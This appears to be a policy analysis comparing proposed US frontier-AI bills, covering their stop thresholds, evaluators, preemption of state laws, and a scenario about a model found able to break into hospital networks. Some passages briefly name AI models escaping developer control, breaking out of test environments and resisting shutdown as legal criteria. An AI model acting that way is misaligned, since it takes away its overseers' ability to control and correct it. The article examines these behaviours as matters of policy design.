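| FRONTIER Act | If the commerce secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | Licensed evaluators and a new Commerce office | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days unless officials renew or replace them |
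| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Before release, if the developer has not joined federal testing | Which tests reveal the important dangers | The Energy Department | The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before release, if it counts as superintelligence | What superintelligence is, and that it isn't worth the risk | A new federal agency | The pause ends once the agency exists, but the ban remains |

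None of these proposals is law. Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it in committee in September. Anthropic has privately shared its draft with members of Congress. Winter and Bullock report that people have treated the Hawley-Blumenthal bill as a way to send a message and have not given it a serious chance of passing. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

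Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act set almost the same threshold for stopping a model: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that in Anthropic's version the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The biggest difference is that Anthropic's draft would make the Commerce Department persuade a federal judge before stopping a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop it first and defend the decision later. Under either bill, no other federal official could block a model on these grounds, so the White House could not improvise as it did with Mythos.

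The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. A developer that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and earned more than $50 million would need a public safety plan and a yearly audit. The largest developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would also have to hire a licensed evaluator that reports at least every six months. The calculation count includes later training, which helps address Ball's complaint that older thresholds missed the first reasoning models.

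These evaluators would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is flawed because a developer could meet it while leaving out a worthwhile safeguard. If project B's expected harm were 15 instead of 20, its benefits of 16 would exceed the harm and it would pass, even if the firm had left out a safeguard that would have prevented 10 of the harm at a cost of 4.

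*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that officials could raise the bill's size thresholds as technology changed, but not lower them. If someone learned to build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, the law would not cover that model until Congress acted. The bill's definition of "imminent", a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, is more flexible. Read literally, it could cover a risk that exists today but would not cause harm for years.

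The bill also doesn't pay for the expertise it needs. An earlier draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June as the Great American AI Act, would have authorized $100 million a year for the government's testing center, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. It would also have let the center pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale. The July bill gives most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce, with no authorized budget or special hiring power, and calls for the main rules within 180 days. The under secretary may charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

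The two proposals at the ends of the table depend heavily on their definitions. The Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown switch and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. That would be too late for damage that can't be undone. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring. Existing models might qualify if any one of these were enough, but if a model had to meet every criterion, it might be extremely dangerous before the ban applied.

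### Who should regulate, Washington or the states?

Preemption can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act sets a ceiling for rules on what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, how outsiders audit them and which incidents they report. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Their attorneys general could request incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. The wording may cause lawsuits, because it bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" and it is unclear whether that covers obligations already in force.

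Earlier attempts to override state AI laws went much further. In 2025, a House proposal would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. It offered hardly any federal oversight in return (Hung, 2026), and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked for three years state rules on how companies build models, with the federal audit and disclosure duties expiring at the same time. The FRONTIER Act covers fewer state rules but has no expiry date.

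Supporters of a ceiling want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned that fifty sets of rules could make America fall behind China. Winter and Bullock agree that the federal government should eventually regulate frontier models, because people use them across state lines and no state is likely to build the necessary expertise. But they call the burden of the patchwork almost purely hypothetical so far.

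The largest companies could afford even a bad patchwork of state paperwork requirements. If each of the fifty states made a company hire a separate team of 100 specialists, at $500,000 a year per specialist, the company would spend $2.5 billion a year. For the four companies that together plan $725 billion of capital spending, the total would be $10 billion, or about 1.4 percent of that planned spending. Conflicting rules and separate approvals would be much worse, because hiring more people doesn't help a company when one state forbids what another requires.

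Opponents of preemption see the states as a backstop because Congress rarely passes anything. The labor federation AFL-CIO and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the June draft for this reason. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the draft's approach to preemption as softer, with compromises on scope and timing.

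Winter and Bullock suggest that a federal rule override only state rules of the same kind, so that a federal disclosure duty would override only state disclosure duties. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this, which makes it much better than the 2025 proposal. But if its unfunded office failed to do its job, the states could not step in. Congress could reduce that danger by delaying preemption until the federal rules are in force and the office has the staff to apply them.

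Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is now reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The new version would give up some uniformity to keep the backstop. Americans for Responsible Innovation had also complained, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. The July text lets members of the public report serious incidents confidentially, but that won't stop a company from firing an employee it suspects of reporting.

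### A dangerous discovery before release

Suppose one of the largest developers is four weeks from releasing a model when its own tests show that the model can break into hospital networks without help. The company estimates that a criminal could use the model to do $2 billion of damage.

The company could probably release the model anyway under the American rules in force in December 2026. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) reports that an executive order from June asks developers to submit such models for government review 30 days before release, but that the order is voluntary. California would require the company to publish a summary of its risk assessment and follow its own safety plan. If the plan forbade the release, releasing the model could cost the company up to $1 million.

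Under Anthropic's draft, the outside evaluator would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it judged the risk imminent. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to block the release. Requiring a judge's order protects the company from a mistaken or vindictive official, but the judge has to act before the release date, because an order would be useless if the company had already published the model's weights.

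The FRONTIER Act would not require the company to report the discovery at once, because finding a dangerous ability in a planned test isn't an incident under the bill. Losing control of the model during the test would count as one, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. The company's licensed evaluator would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could then immediately stop the release for up to 45 days. The company could request a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within 30 days of the request. To extend the stop by another 90 days, the secretary would need to make a written finding, which the company could challenge in court.

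The order could also exempt some users. Hospitals and software companies could use the model to find and repair flaws while everyone else waited, much as Anthropic arranged with Mythos. If the company ignored the order, it could face a civil fine of up to $10 million a day. A model that brings in $1 billion a month earns about $33 million a day, so the fine might not deter the company. Up to ten years in prison for anyone who willfully broke the order would probably be a stronger deterrent.

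Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the result would depend on whether the model met the definition, which includes breaking into secured systems as one of its criteria. If the model qualified, the company could not release it, even with safeguards that made it harmless to hospitals. If the ban also covered private releases, hospitals could not use the model to find their own weaknesses before a foreign developer released something similar.
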